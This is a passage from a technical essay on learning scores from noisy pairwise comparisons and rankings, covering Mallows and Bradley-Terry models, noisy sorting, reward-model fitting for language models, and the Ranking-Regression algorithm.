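Here d is the Kendall-Tau distance with each reversed pair counted once, β is a positive constant, and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reversed pair multiplies the probability by e^(−β), so a larger β means more accurate rankings. Suppose there are three items and e^(−β) = ¼. The true ranking then has a probability of 61 per cent. The two rankings with one reversed pair have 15 per cent each, the two with two reversed pairs have 4 per cent each, and the fully reversed ranking has 1 per cent.

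Noisy comparisons give the same probabilities as the Mallows model if we discard every set of answers that contains a cycle. If each comparison is correct with probability 0.8, every wrong answer multiplies the probability of a set by 0.2/0.8 = ¼, as every reversal does in the Mallows model. This procedure keeps 84 per cent of the sets with three items, but only about one in 1,900 with ten.

The surviving sets are much more accurate than typical ones. In a Mallows ranking with e^(−β) = ¼, the best item comes first about three-quarters of the time, however long the list. Braverman and Mossel show that in an unfiltered set of noisy comparisons, the chance that the best item has the most wins falls roughly as 1/√n. A Mallows ranking is a much better starting point than the same number of independent comparisons with the same β.

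If several judges independently rank the same items under a Mallows model, the most likely true order is the one with the smallest total distance from their rankings. Finding it is computationally hard in general. Braverman and Mossel show that sorting items by their average position gives a good first guess, and that an algorithm can then find the best order by searching near that guess. With r rankings, each item's average position is typically within O((log n)/(βr)) of its true position.

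### From noisy comparisons to a ranking

Noisy sorting connects the per-pair accuracy model with the noisy-ranking model. Braverman and Mossel assume that the learner gets one answer for each pair, and that each answer is independently correct with probability at least ½ + λ. The learner then looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. If all answers are equally reliable, this is also the ranking under which the answers are most likely.

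The ranking with the fewest upsets is unlikely to be far from the true ranking. A ranking that differs from the true one on d pairs can have as few upsets only if at least half of the answers about those pairs are wrong. For λ = 0.3, Braverman and Mossel's bound on this probability is e^(−0.18d), which is 17 per cent for d = 10 and less than one in ten million for d = 100. There are more rankings with larger d, but once d exceeds a certain multiple of n, their number grows too slowly to offset the falling probability that each one has as few upsets as the true ranking.

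With high probability, the chosen ranking therefore has only order n reversals among its n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and no item is more than order log n places from its true position. Xu and colleagues state the first result as a Kendall-Tau sum of at most cn, where c depends on λ and on the required probability of success. In their noisy-ranking model this means ν = c/n, so the share of reversed pairs shrinks as the list grows, although the share of wrong comparisons does not. With λ = 0.3 and 1,000 items, up to a fifth of the 499,500 comparisons, about 100,000, may be wrong on average. A list ten times as long could have about 100 times as many wrong comparisons, but the bound on reversals would be only ten times as large.

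The theorem describes how errors grow with the length of the list, and its guarantee for a particular list may be weak. For λ = 0.3, the condition in the 2007 proof is met only if the bound allows items to be about 100 places from their true positions on average. In a random order of 357 listings, the average would be about 119 places. The proof uses loose bounds, so the method probably does much better, but the theorem does not show by how much.

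Order n is still the best possible rate with one answer per pair. Suppose every answer is correct with probability 0.8. As with error-free answers, only a direct comparison can order two items that are adjacent in the true order, and the single answer about that pair is wrong a fifth of the time. Averaged over all possible true orders, any algorithm must therefore reverse at least a fifth of the adjacent pairs, or about 71 of 356 for the Seattle listings.

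Finding the ranking with the fewest upsets is NP-hard for arbitrary answers, so no known algorithm is fast on every input. The task is easier when errors are random. Braverman and Mossel's algorithm adds items one at a time and updates the best ranking after each addition. The best rankings before and after an addition are both close to the truth, so no item needs to move far and the algorithm has to check only local rearrangements. Its running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows rapidly as λ approaches zero. Penna (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, gives an algorithm with the same order of accuracy and a running time of order n log n. It works when the error rate is below 25 per cent, and the rate in these examples is 20 per cent.

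If the learner can use earlier answers to choose the next question, Braverman and Mossel's method needs only order n log n comparisons, rather than one for every pair. This is the same order as sorting without errors, although the constant increases as the answers become less reliable.

### Seeing only some of the pairs

A learner that cannot choose its questions does much worse. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, calculate the smallest expected number of reversals that any method can guarantee in the worst case. This number is of order n/(pλ²) if the learner sees each pair with probability p, and n³/(Nλ²) if it sees N comparisons of random pairs. Neither rate exceeds order n², because there are no more pairs to reverse. Below that limit, seeing half as many pairs doubles the error, and halving λ quadruples it.

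These formulas show the value of choosing which comparisons to make. For a fixed λ, order n log n well-chosen comparisons lead to order n reversals. The same number of random comparisons guarantees only a bound of order n²/log n reversals, a much larger share of all pairs.

In the Seattle experiment, workers saw about 3 per cent of the pairs. If their accuracy had been 80 per cent, n/(pλ²) would be about 137,000, which is more than n² (about 127,000). The formula omits constant factors, so it cannot give a precise error for 357 listings, but it suggests that these comparisons alone could not have guaranteed an accurate ranking.

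Xu and colleagues got that information from the items' features. They trained a ranking support vector machine, which learns a scoring rule from features and comparisons, and ranked the items by its scores. In a simulation with 1,000 training items, the ranking's error ν was 11.8 per cent on the training items and 13.8 per cent on a validation set. The method can correctly place an item that workers compared with few others, but only if items with similar features have similar scores.

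Mao and colleagues instead developed a faster method that uses only the comparisons. It first ranks items by their number of wins. If one item has many more wins than another, the algorithm treats their order as settled and replaces the observed answer with an estimate of the overall accuracy. This removes some of the randomness from the counts, so the next round can settle more pairs. The algorithm's guarantee requires every pair to have the same accuracy, but their formulas for the best possible error also allow accuracies to differ between pairs, as long as all are above ½ + λ. The formulas still hold if an adversary corrects some of the wrong answers, a change that seems helpful but makes estimation harder in some other statistical problems.

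### Why the gaps remain unknown

Some of these models leave even the order uncertain. Suppose a judge ranks five cakes and the learner knows only that ν is at most 0.08. The true order could be the reported one or any of the four that differ from it by one swap of neighbours. There are 49 possible orders, out of 120, if ν can be as high as 0.32. Repeating the same ranking would not narrow them down.

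Per-pair accuracy with fresh errors is more informative, because enough answers about every pair would reveal the complete order, but it provides no more than an error-free ranking does. A monotone transformation of the scores leaves the true order unchanged, so each report stays right or wrong. The values of λ and ν and the probability of any ranking in the Mallows model also stay the same. Xu and colleagues' 2017 paper uses this fact in a proof to rescale a scoring function to lie between 0 and 1 without changing its comparison error.

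Repeated answers also show how accurate people are on each pair, but the learner can infer the size of the gaps from this only by assuming that accuracy depends on the gap in a known way. Suppose workers correctly judge letting B to be more expensive than A 95 per cent of the time, and C to be more expensive than B 80 per cent of the time. Setting λ = 0.3 only requires a minimum accuracy, so the prices could be $60, $230 and $240, or $60, $90 and $240. In the second case the gap between A and B is the smaller one, but workers may find that pair easier to judge because the two descriptions are almost identical except that B has an extra bedroom.

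## When choice frequencies reveal the spacing of scores

People who sometimes make mistakes can give a learner more information than people who never do. If workers are right 55 per cent of the time about one pair of lettings and 99 per cent of the time about another, their error rates may be evidence that the scores in the first pair are closer together.

The learner needs three assumptions to turn this evidence into scores. Choices must be random, so that the same question gets different answers, each with a stable probability. This probability must depend only on the difference between the two items' scores:

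P(i beats j) = F(f(i) − f(j)).

Suppose P(i beats j) = F(f(i) − f(j)), where f gives each item's score and the link function F is strictly increasing and the same for every pair. The learner must also know F. It can then find P(i beats j) from repeated answers and invert F to get the gap between the scores, f(i) − f(j) = F⁻¹(P(i beats j)).

The easiest of these assumptions to accept is that choices are random. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, start by observing that people do not always make the same choice from the same options, even when circumstances seem identical. The assumptions about the link function are harder to defend.

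### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic link, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If i scores t more than j, then i wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and loses with probability e^(−t)/(1 + e^(−t)). The ratio of these probabilities, the odds, is eᵗ, so

log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = f(i) − f(j).

Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B in 73.1 per cent of comparisons. The odds are 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72, which has a natural logarithm of 1, so A scores one more than B. If judges prefer A to answer D 95 per cent of the time, the odds are 19 and the gap is about 2.94. Setting A's score to zero puts B at −1 and D at −2.94, and the learner can place any other answer that a chain of comparisons connects to A. Any two sets of scores that fit the same probabilities have the same gaps, so they can differ only by an added constant.

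The model therefore fixes the unit of the scores as well as the ratios of the gaps, but the unit depends on the judges' noise. A gap of 1 means that the better item wins 73.1 per cent of the time. If workers' choices follow a logistic curve in the price difference divided by $50, the model recovers prices in units of $50, and a learner who doesn't know the $50 figure cannot convert them into dollars. If the workers were more careful and the figure were $25, the model would place the same lettings twice as far apart.

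Judges can differ by more than this. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The slopes of the participants' logistic curves ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one step, the lowest and highest slopes imply accuracies of about 61 and 94 per cent. A learner who fitted the standard model to each participant separately would find gaps six times as large for the participant with the steepest curve as for the one with the shallowest.

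Several arguments lead to the logistic link. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. In 1955, I. J. Good derived it by requiring odds to multiply along a chain. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each item can be given a score such that the log odds between two items are the difference between their scores. Another derivation requires each item's total number of wins to contain all the information in the results about the scores, which also forces the odds to multiply.

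Large gaps are difficult to measure because mistakes about them are rare. If the higher-scored item has a true win rate of 73.1 per cent, the gap estimated from 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.23. If its true win rate is 99.9 per cent, there is a nine-in-ten chance that it wins all 100 comparisons, and the estimated gap is then infinite. As judges approach perfect accuracy, the learner can recover only the order of the scores.

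### Thurstone's link and the difficulty of testing it

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person perceives each item's score with a random error and chooses the item whose perceived score is higher. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the link between score differences and choice probabilities is the cumulative normal curve. If they instead follow an extreme-value distribution, also called the double exponential, the link is logistic. Hamilton and colleagues report a psychological rationale for each distribution: errors are approximately normal if a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, and can follow an extreme-value distribution if it is the strongest of them.

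Comparisons of pairs cannot fully determine the distribution of these errors. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets by making the probability of choosing an item proportional to e raised to its score. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, asked which error distributions make Thurstone's theory equivalent to Luce's. Several distributions do so for pairs, including the extreme-value distribution, which is the only one that does so for choices among three items. An experimenter therefore needs choices from larger sets to learn how the errors are distributed. Pairs are enough to learn the gaps between scores, because all the distributions that match Luce's theory for pairs have the same logistic link.

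Normal errors give a slightly different link from the logistic. Suppose A beats B, and B beats C, each 73.1 per cent of the time. Under the logistic link both gaps are 1, so the gap from A to C is 2 and A should beat C 88.1 per cent of the time. Under the normal link both gaps are 0.616 standard deviations, so the gap from A to C is 1.232 and A should beat C 89.1 per cent of the time.

Testing a link requires at least three items, so that two gaps predict a third. With only one pair, any win rate fits some gap. In this example, each pair would need about 8,000 independent answers before the one-point difference between the predictions was twice its standard error. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

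The links differ more in the sizes they give for large gaps than for small ones. The following table shows the gap that each link implies for a given win rate, with the gap at 73.1 per cent set to 1.

| Win rate | Gap under the logistic link | Gap under the normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.78 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.02 |

A model can therefore fit mostly close comparisons well and still be wrong about the largest gaps. Collecting more data from lopsided comparisons may not settle the size of those gaps either, because careless errors matter more in such comparisons. If judges click the wrong button once in every 100 answers, no item can win more than 99 per cent of the time, and both links will understate any gap that would otherwise produce a higher win rate.

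### Gaps without a known link

With enough items, the learner does not need to know the link. If the probability of winning depends only on the gap between scores, pairs with equal win rates have equal gaps, whatever the link. For example, if A beats B as often as B beats C, then B's score is halfway between the other two. With many items, the learner can look for a sequence in which each item beats the next 60 per cent of the time. The scores in this sequence are equally spaced, so the learner can find the relative sizes of larger gaps by counting the steps in each.

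Three items are usually too few to reveal the spacing of scores. Suppose A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. The gap from A to B must be larger than the gap from B to C, but it could be slightly larger or 100 times as large, because some increasing link would produce these win rates in either case.

To see why more items remove this freedom, suppose scores f with link F give the same choice probabilities as scores h with a different link G. Then F(f(i) − f(j)) = G(h(i) − h(j)) for every pair of items i and j. Each gap in h is therefore an increasing function m of the corresponding gap in f, where m applies F and then the inverse of G.

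Now take three items, i, j and k. Let u be the gap in f from i to j, and v the gap from j to k. The gap from i to k is u + v. Gaps in h must also add up, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If the items are varied enough for it to hold throughout an interval around zero, it implies that m(2u) = 2m(u), m(u/3) = m(u)/3, and m(qu) = q·m(u) for any fraction q, as long as the arguments stay within the interval. Because m is increasing, the same rule must hold for irrational q. Therefore m(t) = at for some positive a, and h(x) = a·f(x) + b, so the choice probabilities identify the scores up to an affine transformation.

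The economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions on the choice probabilities in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). The main one is that a beats b at least as often as c beats d exactly when a beats c at least as often as b beats d. This must be true if probabilities depend on gaps, since f(a) − f(b) ≥ f(c) − f(d) can be rearranged as f(a) − f(c) ≥ f(b) − f(d). Debreu also required the items to cover all intermediate probabilities. For example, if b beats a 60 per cent of the time and c beats a 80 per cent of the time, then for every rate in between, some item must beat a at exactly that rate. Under these conditions, there are scores whose gaps have the same order as the choice probabilities, and these scores are unique up to an affine transformation.

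*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the Cauchy argument to language models. If prompts have at least three possible answers and the gaps are varied enough, comparisons within prompts identify the rewards up to one positive factor shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. This is enough to find the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed distance of a reference model. The constants do not affect which policy is best, and neither does the shared factor, because the distance limit determines how far the policy can move.

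Kallus's methods modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO calculates an answer's score from the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. It then adjusts the new model until these scores fit the comparisons through a logistic link. Kallus keeps this way of scoring answers but offers three alternatives to the logistic link:

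- PSPO sorts the compared pairs by their current score gap and finds the non-decreasing link that best fits the choices. It then adjusts the policy, and repeats both steps.
- OSPO estimates the probability of winning at each gap by averaging choices over pairs with similar gaps. Small errors in this estimate have little effect on the policy.
- RSPO avoids estimating a link. It compares pairs with other pairs, and favours policies that give larger gaps to pairs in which the first answer won than to pairs in which it lost.

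Kallus proves that PSPO approaches the best policy as data accumulate, but gives no rate. For one class of flexible policies, the upper bound on the error falls roughly as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, where n is the amount of data. Halving the bound would therefore take about 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times with RSPO. Either method may do better than its bound.

Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices among ten actions, with 1,000 comparisons in each of 1,000 runs. The link ranged from logistic to one where choices were close to random for score gaps below a threshold and almost always correct above it. All the methods did well with the logistic link. As the link moved away from logistic, DPO's average reward fell, and so did RSPO's, because its practical version uses a logistic curve in its training objective. PSPO's results changed little with the link,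 but OSPO did best throughout.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on comparisons for 5,000 prompts. DPO again deteriorated more than Kallus's methods as the link became less logistic. RSPO was the most stable of those methods this time, while OSPO and PSPO gave noisier results. The experiment had only four runs, and a program generated the choices from another model's reward scores. Both experiments therefore show that a wrong link can damage training, but not how far real judges depart from the logistic link. Their simulated choices also all obeyed the assumption that only the gap between scores matters.

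### Choices that depend on more than the gap

That assumption has a consequence that experimenters can test without knowing the link. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the gap from A to C is larger than the gap from A to B or the gap from B to C. A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B and B beats C. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity.

Exceptions to strong transitivity are easy to imagine. Suppose travellers choose a flat over a houseboat 51 per cent of the time, and choose the flat with free breakfast over the flat alone 99 per cent of the time. Strong transitivity requires the flat with breakfast to beat the houseboat at least 99 per cent of the time. But breakfast will not sway many people who want to sleep on a boat, so the true figure might be 53 per cent. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of empirical cases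 in which strong transitivity fails but a weaker condition holds. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the less frequent of those two wins. The paper's model divides the difference in scores by a measure of how dissimilar the items are. A small advantage is therefore easier to see when the items are similar, which Debreu's conditions do not allow.

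The Bradley-Terry model needs a stricter condition. Pukdee and colleagues show that choice probabilities fit the model exactly when we can assign each answer a positive number so that the odds between any two compared answers equal the ratio of their numbers. They also show that this condition holds if a dataset's winning and losing answers to each prompt are drawn independently. Suppose A makes up 50 per cent of winners and 20 per cent of losers, while B makes up 30 per cent of each. Then A beats B with probability 0.5 × 0.3 and loses to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2, so the odds are 2.5. Dividing each answer's share of winners by its share of losers gives 2.5 for A and 1 for B, and the ratio of these numbers matches the odds. A developer can arrange this independence by taking preferred answers from one model and rejected answers from another. It is likely to fail if someone writes each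 preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

When the condition fails, the fit still returns the closest approximation to the true choice probabilities, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two distributions. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the best-fitting scores were the same whether or not the choices obeyed the model. Increasing the data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons brought the learned scores close to the best-fitting ones in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was wrong. Because the scores stabilized in both cases, their stability was not evidence that the model was correct.

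The best fit can even reverse an order that the majority gets right. Xing writes the log odds for a pair as

η + β·Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that a judge would find after full consideration, β is the attention the pair receives, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. Judges choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent of the time, and B over C 88 per cent of the time, because B's advantage over C is much easier to notice. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B comes first, although most judges prefer A to both of the others. More data of the same kind would only confirm these scores.

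A more flexible model also cannot recover the rewards from the choice probabilities alone. For example, log odds of 1 fit a reward gap of 1 with attention of 1, a gap of 10 with attention of 0.1, or a gap of −1 with attention of 1 and a default of 2. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces every choice probability in a dataset. If there are no defaults but attention can differ from pair to pair, any rewards whose order agrees with the majority on every pair will fit. Choice frequencies then determine no more than error-free comparisons do, and the learner needs other information, such as items with known scores, to separate noise from reward.

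Xing also looked for signs of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model has a Bradley-Terry score, the log odds around any cycle of models add up to zero. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models. The part of the log odds that no scores could reproduce accounted for 4.2 per cent of their total squared size. Chance alone would have produced 2.5 per cent on average, and 4.2 per cent or more in fewer than one case in 100.

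The votes therefore do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose about 0.003 bits of information per comparison, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Uneven attention or combining votes from different people and prompts could explain the misfit. The result also became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The approximation seems good for predicting which model people will prefer, but a close fit to the votes does not establish that the gaps between scores measure how much better one model is than another.

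### Trivial and vital improvements

Even without cycles, a high win rate may be a poor measure of an improvement's importance. For example, one edit to an answer about a child's medicine might correct an obvious spelling mistake, while another corrects a tenfold overdose. If judges notice both, each corrected answer might beat the original 99 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements a gap of 4.6, although one could save the child's life. The model can also undervalue an improvement that judges overlook. If they rarely notice the overdose, the safer answer may win only slightly more than half the time, and the model will estimate a gap close to zero.

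More comparisons can expose the mistake when both improvements concern the same prompt. Judges could choose between an answer with the right dose and bad spelling, and one with the wrong dose and good spelling. Equal gaps of 4.6 imply that each should win half the time. If nearly everyone chooses the right dose, the learner can reject the assumption that only the gap matters, whether or not the link is known. This test is not possible if one change improves a medical answer and the other a poem, because judges do not compare answers to different prompts.

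Another reply is that people take more care over important choices. The right dose may win 99.99 per cent of the time, giving it a gap of 9.2, twice that of the spelling correction. Detecting this would take tens of thousands of answers about each kind of improvement and almost no accidental clicks. It would also require people's care to increase with importance in exactly the way the link assumes, which the frequencies alone cannot confirm.

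The defender may instead define the score as whatever governs choices. Two improvements with the same win rate then have equal score gaps by definition. This definition is reasonable for predicting further choices, but the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF also trades gains on some prompts against losses on others. Whitfill and Slocum's two developers agree on every comparison but care about different prompts. Choice frequencies would help to distinguish these developers only if their priorities affected how often they made mistakes.

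The case for inferring the spacing of scores from choice frequencies is strongest when errors come from difficulty in judging the quantity of interest. For example, when people compare weights by hand, they make more mistakes as the weights get closer. For the quality of an answer, we need separate evidence that people make fewer mistakes when the difference matters more, such as a direct measure of the strength of preference.

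### One answer per pair

So far the learner has known how often each item wins, but most preference datasets do not contain these frequencies. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes the common practice of generating a few answers to each prompt and labelling either one pair or all the pairs. Each pair usually gets a single label, so the data show which answer won once but not how often it would win.

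If a prompt has two answers and one label, a learner that gives each answer its own score cannot estimate the gap between them, because the best fit puts the winner infinitely far above the loser. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the estimated scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. A single comparison cannot meet this condition.

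Reward models avoid the need to repeat each comparison by using the same function for all answers. In the simplest case, described by Liu, Shi and Sun, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and answer. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model then becomes logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 different pairs in which the answers' features differ only because one answer includes an extra worked example. If the answer with the extra example wins 731 times, its estimated advantage is 1, the same as if it had won 731 of 1,000 repeats of a single comparison.

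With a known link, we can use single labels to test assumptions about the function that error-free comparisons cannot test. If price is a linear function of a flat's features, an extra bedroom adds the same amount to a small flat as to a large one, so the flat with the extra bedroom should win equally often in both cases. If price is the exponential of a linear function, the extra bedroom adds more to the price of a large flat, so the flat with the extra bedroom should win more often when both flats are large.

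But a shared function does not show whether the choices were random. The 731 wins could come from 1,000 pairs, each with a 73.1 per cent chance that the judge prefers the extra example. They could also come from judges who would always prefer the extra example in 731 of the pairs and always reject it in the other 269. In that case the apparent noise comes from features that the reward model leaves out, such as whether the example is correct. Adding those features would reduce the noise and increase the estimated gaps, even though the judges and their choices had not changed. A developer would have to ask about some pairs more than once to distinguish the two explanations.

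The training comparisons must also cover the kinds of differences the model will later have to judge. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82.2 per cent of test pairs correctly. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety, ordered 74.0 and 74.8 per cent correctly. Their learned gaps were large, but their training comparisons provided less information about the differences between the test answers. The model trained on the fourth dataset, SHP, had smaller gaps, but its training comparisons covered those differences better, and it ordered 78.4 per cent correctly.

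Using one function to score answers to all prompts does not determine the separate constant for each prompt, because a feature shared by every answer to a prompt, such as the question being medical, cancels out of every comparison. The shared function puts score gaps from different prompts on one scale, so a developer can compare an improvement to a medical answer with an improvement to a poem. But this comparison is only as reliable as the assumption that judges' choices depend on the gap in the same way for medicine as for poetry.

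## Fixing the scale with a few numeric labels

A learner who does not trust choice frequencies to measure gaps can ask for some numeric labels instead. With a good ranking, each label also helps narrow the possible values of unlabelled items. Suppose a learner has ranked 1,000 holiday flats by price without error. If the 400th flat costs $90 and the 420th costs $94, the 19 unlabelled flats between them must each cost between $90 and $94.

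### Ranking-Regression

Xu and colleagues build on this idea in an algorithm called Ranking-Regression, which learns from n items with known features and then predicts the scores of new items:

1. Rank the n items from lowest to highest.
2. Obtain noisy numeric labels for m of them, chosen at random.
3. Smooth the labels by isotonic regression, which finds the values that never decrease along the ranking and have the smallest total squared distance from the labels.
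4. Give each unlabelled item the smoothed label of the nearest labelled item below it in the ranking, or 0 if there is none.
5. To predict the score of a new item, find the ranked item with the most similar features and use its value.

For example, suppose there are ten ranked items, and those at ranks 2, 4, 6 and 8 have labels 1, 3, 2 and 5.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
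| Label | | 1 | | 3 | | 2 | | 5 | | |
| Smoothed label | | 1 | | 2.5 | | 2.5 | | 5 | | |
| Final value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The labels at ranks 4 and 6 are in the wrong order. If the ranking is correct, noise must have reversed them, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, 2.5. Averaging can spread to more labels. If the label at rank 8 were 2.2 instead of 5, it would be below 2.5, and all three items would get the average of 3, 2 and 2.2, which is 2.4. If a new item's features most resemble those of the item at rank 5, the algorithm predicts a score of 2.5, although the item at rank 5 has no label.

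Items ranked below every labelled item are given the value 0, a convention that simplifies the proof. Zero is the midpoint of the assumed range of scores, −M to M, and it would put these items out of order if the lowest smoothed label were negative. But on average only about one item in m + 1 ranks this low, so the convention adds at most about M²/(m + 1) to the mean squared error. Someone pricing flats could sensibly use the lowest smoothed label instead.

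### Why fewer labels are enough

Xu and colleagues keep their earlier assumptions that scores are bounded and that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ˢ, with s between 0 and 1. If the items have d features and the ranking is perfect, the mean squared error for a new item is at most of order

m^(−2/3) + n^(−2s/d),

ignoring logarithmic factors.

The term m^(−2/3) is the error in the smoothed labels. To see where the exponent comes from, suppose the scores rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the ranking, and the learner averages the labels in blocks of k neighbours. Noise in the labels adds an error of order 1/k, and the rise in scores within a block adds one of order (k/m)². These errors balance when k is about m^(2/3), and each is then about m^(−2/3). With 1,000 labels, each block would contain about 100. Isotonic regression finds suitable blocks without being given k, because it averages labels only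 where they are out of order.

The term n^(−2s/d) comes from using a similar item's score for the new item. If n items are spread through a d-dimensional unit cube, the distance from a new item to its nearest neighbour is of order n^(−1/d). For 1,000 items, n^(−1/d) is 0.001 with one feature, 0.1 with three and about 0.5 with ten. The smoothness assumption limits the difference between the two scores to order n^(−s/d), and squaring this gives n^(−2s/d).

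Without a ranking, the best possible error is of order m^(−2s/(2s + d)). The learner has to average the labels of items with similar features to reduce the noise, and when there are many features, few items are similar in all of them. The following table shows how much more data it takes to halve each error when s = 1.

| Features | Labels, without a ranking | Labels, with a perfect ranking | Ranked items |
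|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 20 | 2,048 times | 2.8 times | 1,024 times |

With a ranking, the learner must increase both the number of labels and the number of ranked items to halve the total error. The number of labels it needs no longer depends on the number of features, because the labels only have to calibrate the ranking, which is a one-dimensional list however many features the items have. The ranked items still have to cover the whole feature space, so the learner needs far more of them as the number of features grows. Ranking-Regression therefore helps most when comparisons are much easier to collect than labels. With a single feature and s = 1, labels alone already achieve the rate m^(−2/3), so a ranking does not improve it.

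No other method can improve on either term by more than constant and logarithmic factors. For the first term, Xu and colleagues consider functions that always increase with one feature. That feature already gives the ranking, so comparisons add no information, and the learner can find out how steeply the function rises only from the labels. For the second term, they divide the feature space into 2n cells. At least half of the cells contain none of the n items, and the function may or may not have a small bump in each empty cell. Even exact scores for all n items would not show which empty cells have bumps.

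### Errors in the ranking

If the ranking has a Kendall-Tau error of at most ν, the upper bound becomes

m^(−2/3) + √ν + n^(−2s/d).

The square root arises because a few reversed pairs can give many items the wrong score. Suppose 500 flats cost about $100 and 500 cost about $200, and the reported ranking swaps the 50 flats just below the boundary with the 50 just above it. This reverses 2,500 pairs, so ν is only 0.005. But 100 of the 1,000 flats are on the wrong side of the boundary, and their prices will be wrong by about $100. In examples like this, the share of items with the wrong price is √(2ν).

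Ranking errors may add less to the total error than the upper bound suggests. For s = 1, Xu and colleagues prove that no method can in general reduce the middle term below order ν², unless labels alone would do better. With ν = 0.01, √ν is 0.1 and ν² is 0.0001, so the gap between their upper and lower bounds is large. One possible reason is that the proof of the upper bound allows scores to jump from one extreme to the other between neighbouring ranks, and does not use the smoothness assumption to limit the resulting error.

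A learner can also guard against a bad ranking by holding back some labels for a test. It makes one set of predictions with Ranking-Regression and another by averaging the labels of similar items, then keeps the set that fits the held-back labels better. Xu and colleagues prove that this replaces √ν in the bound with the smaller of √ν and m^(−2s/(2s + d)), the error from using labels alone.

Random errors in individual comparisons do less harm. Under the per-pair accuracy model, noisy sorting produces a ranking with ν of order 1/n, which makes √ν of order 1/√n. When d is at least 4s, this is no larger than n^(−2s/d), so the comparison errors do not affect the overall rate.

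The result is weaker if the data consist of separate rankings with no comparisons between them. Suppose there are k rankings, and the ith has nᵢ items, of which mᵢ have labels. Xu and colleagues give an upper bound of order

m₁^(−2/3) + … + mₖ^(−2/3) + (n₁ + … + nₖ)^(−2s/d).

This bound is small only if each ranking has its own labels. In language-model data, each prompt has its own short ranking of answers, so a developer with 10,000 prompts would have to pay for labels on all of them, unless a shared reward function made labels on one prompt informative about others.

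### Linear scores

If the score is a linear function of the features, the labels only have to determine a multiplier and a constant. Take the earlier example in which a flat costs $20, plus $30 per bedroom and $10 per review point. Comparisons can show that a bedroom is worth three review points, so the learner can give each flat an index equal to three times its bedrooms plus its review score. A flat with one bedroom and a review score of 4 has an index of 7 and costs $90. A flat with three bedrooms and a score of 5 has an index of 14 and costs $160. These two prices are enough to show that each index point adds $10 and that the constant is $20.

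Xu and colleagues' algorithm for this case, Comparison Linear Regression, treats each comparison as a classification problem. It subtracts the second item's features from the first's and looks for a direction v, a vector of length one, such that v·(x₁ − x₂) is positive when the first item won and negative when it lost. It then uses m labels to estimate the length r of the weight vector. With tᵢ = v·xᵢ for each labelled item, the estimate is

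r = Σ tᵢyᵢ / Σ tᵢ².

The predicted score of a new item is r(v·x). This version has no constant term because Xu and colleagues assume that the features are centred on zero and that the score is zero when every feature is zero.

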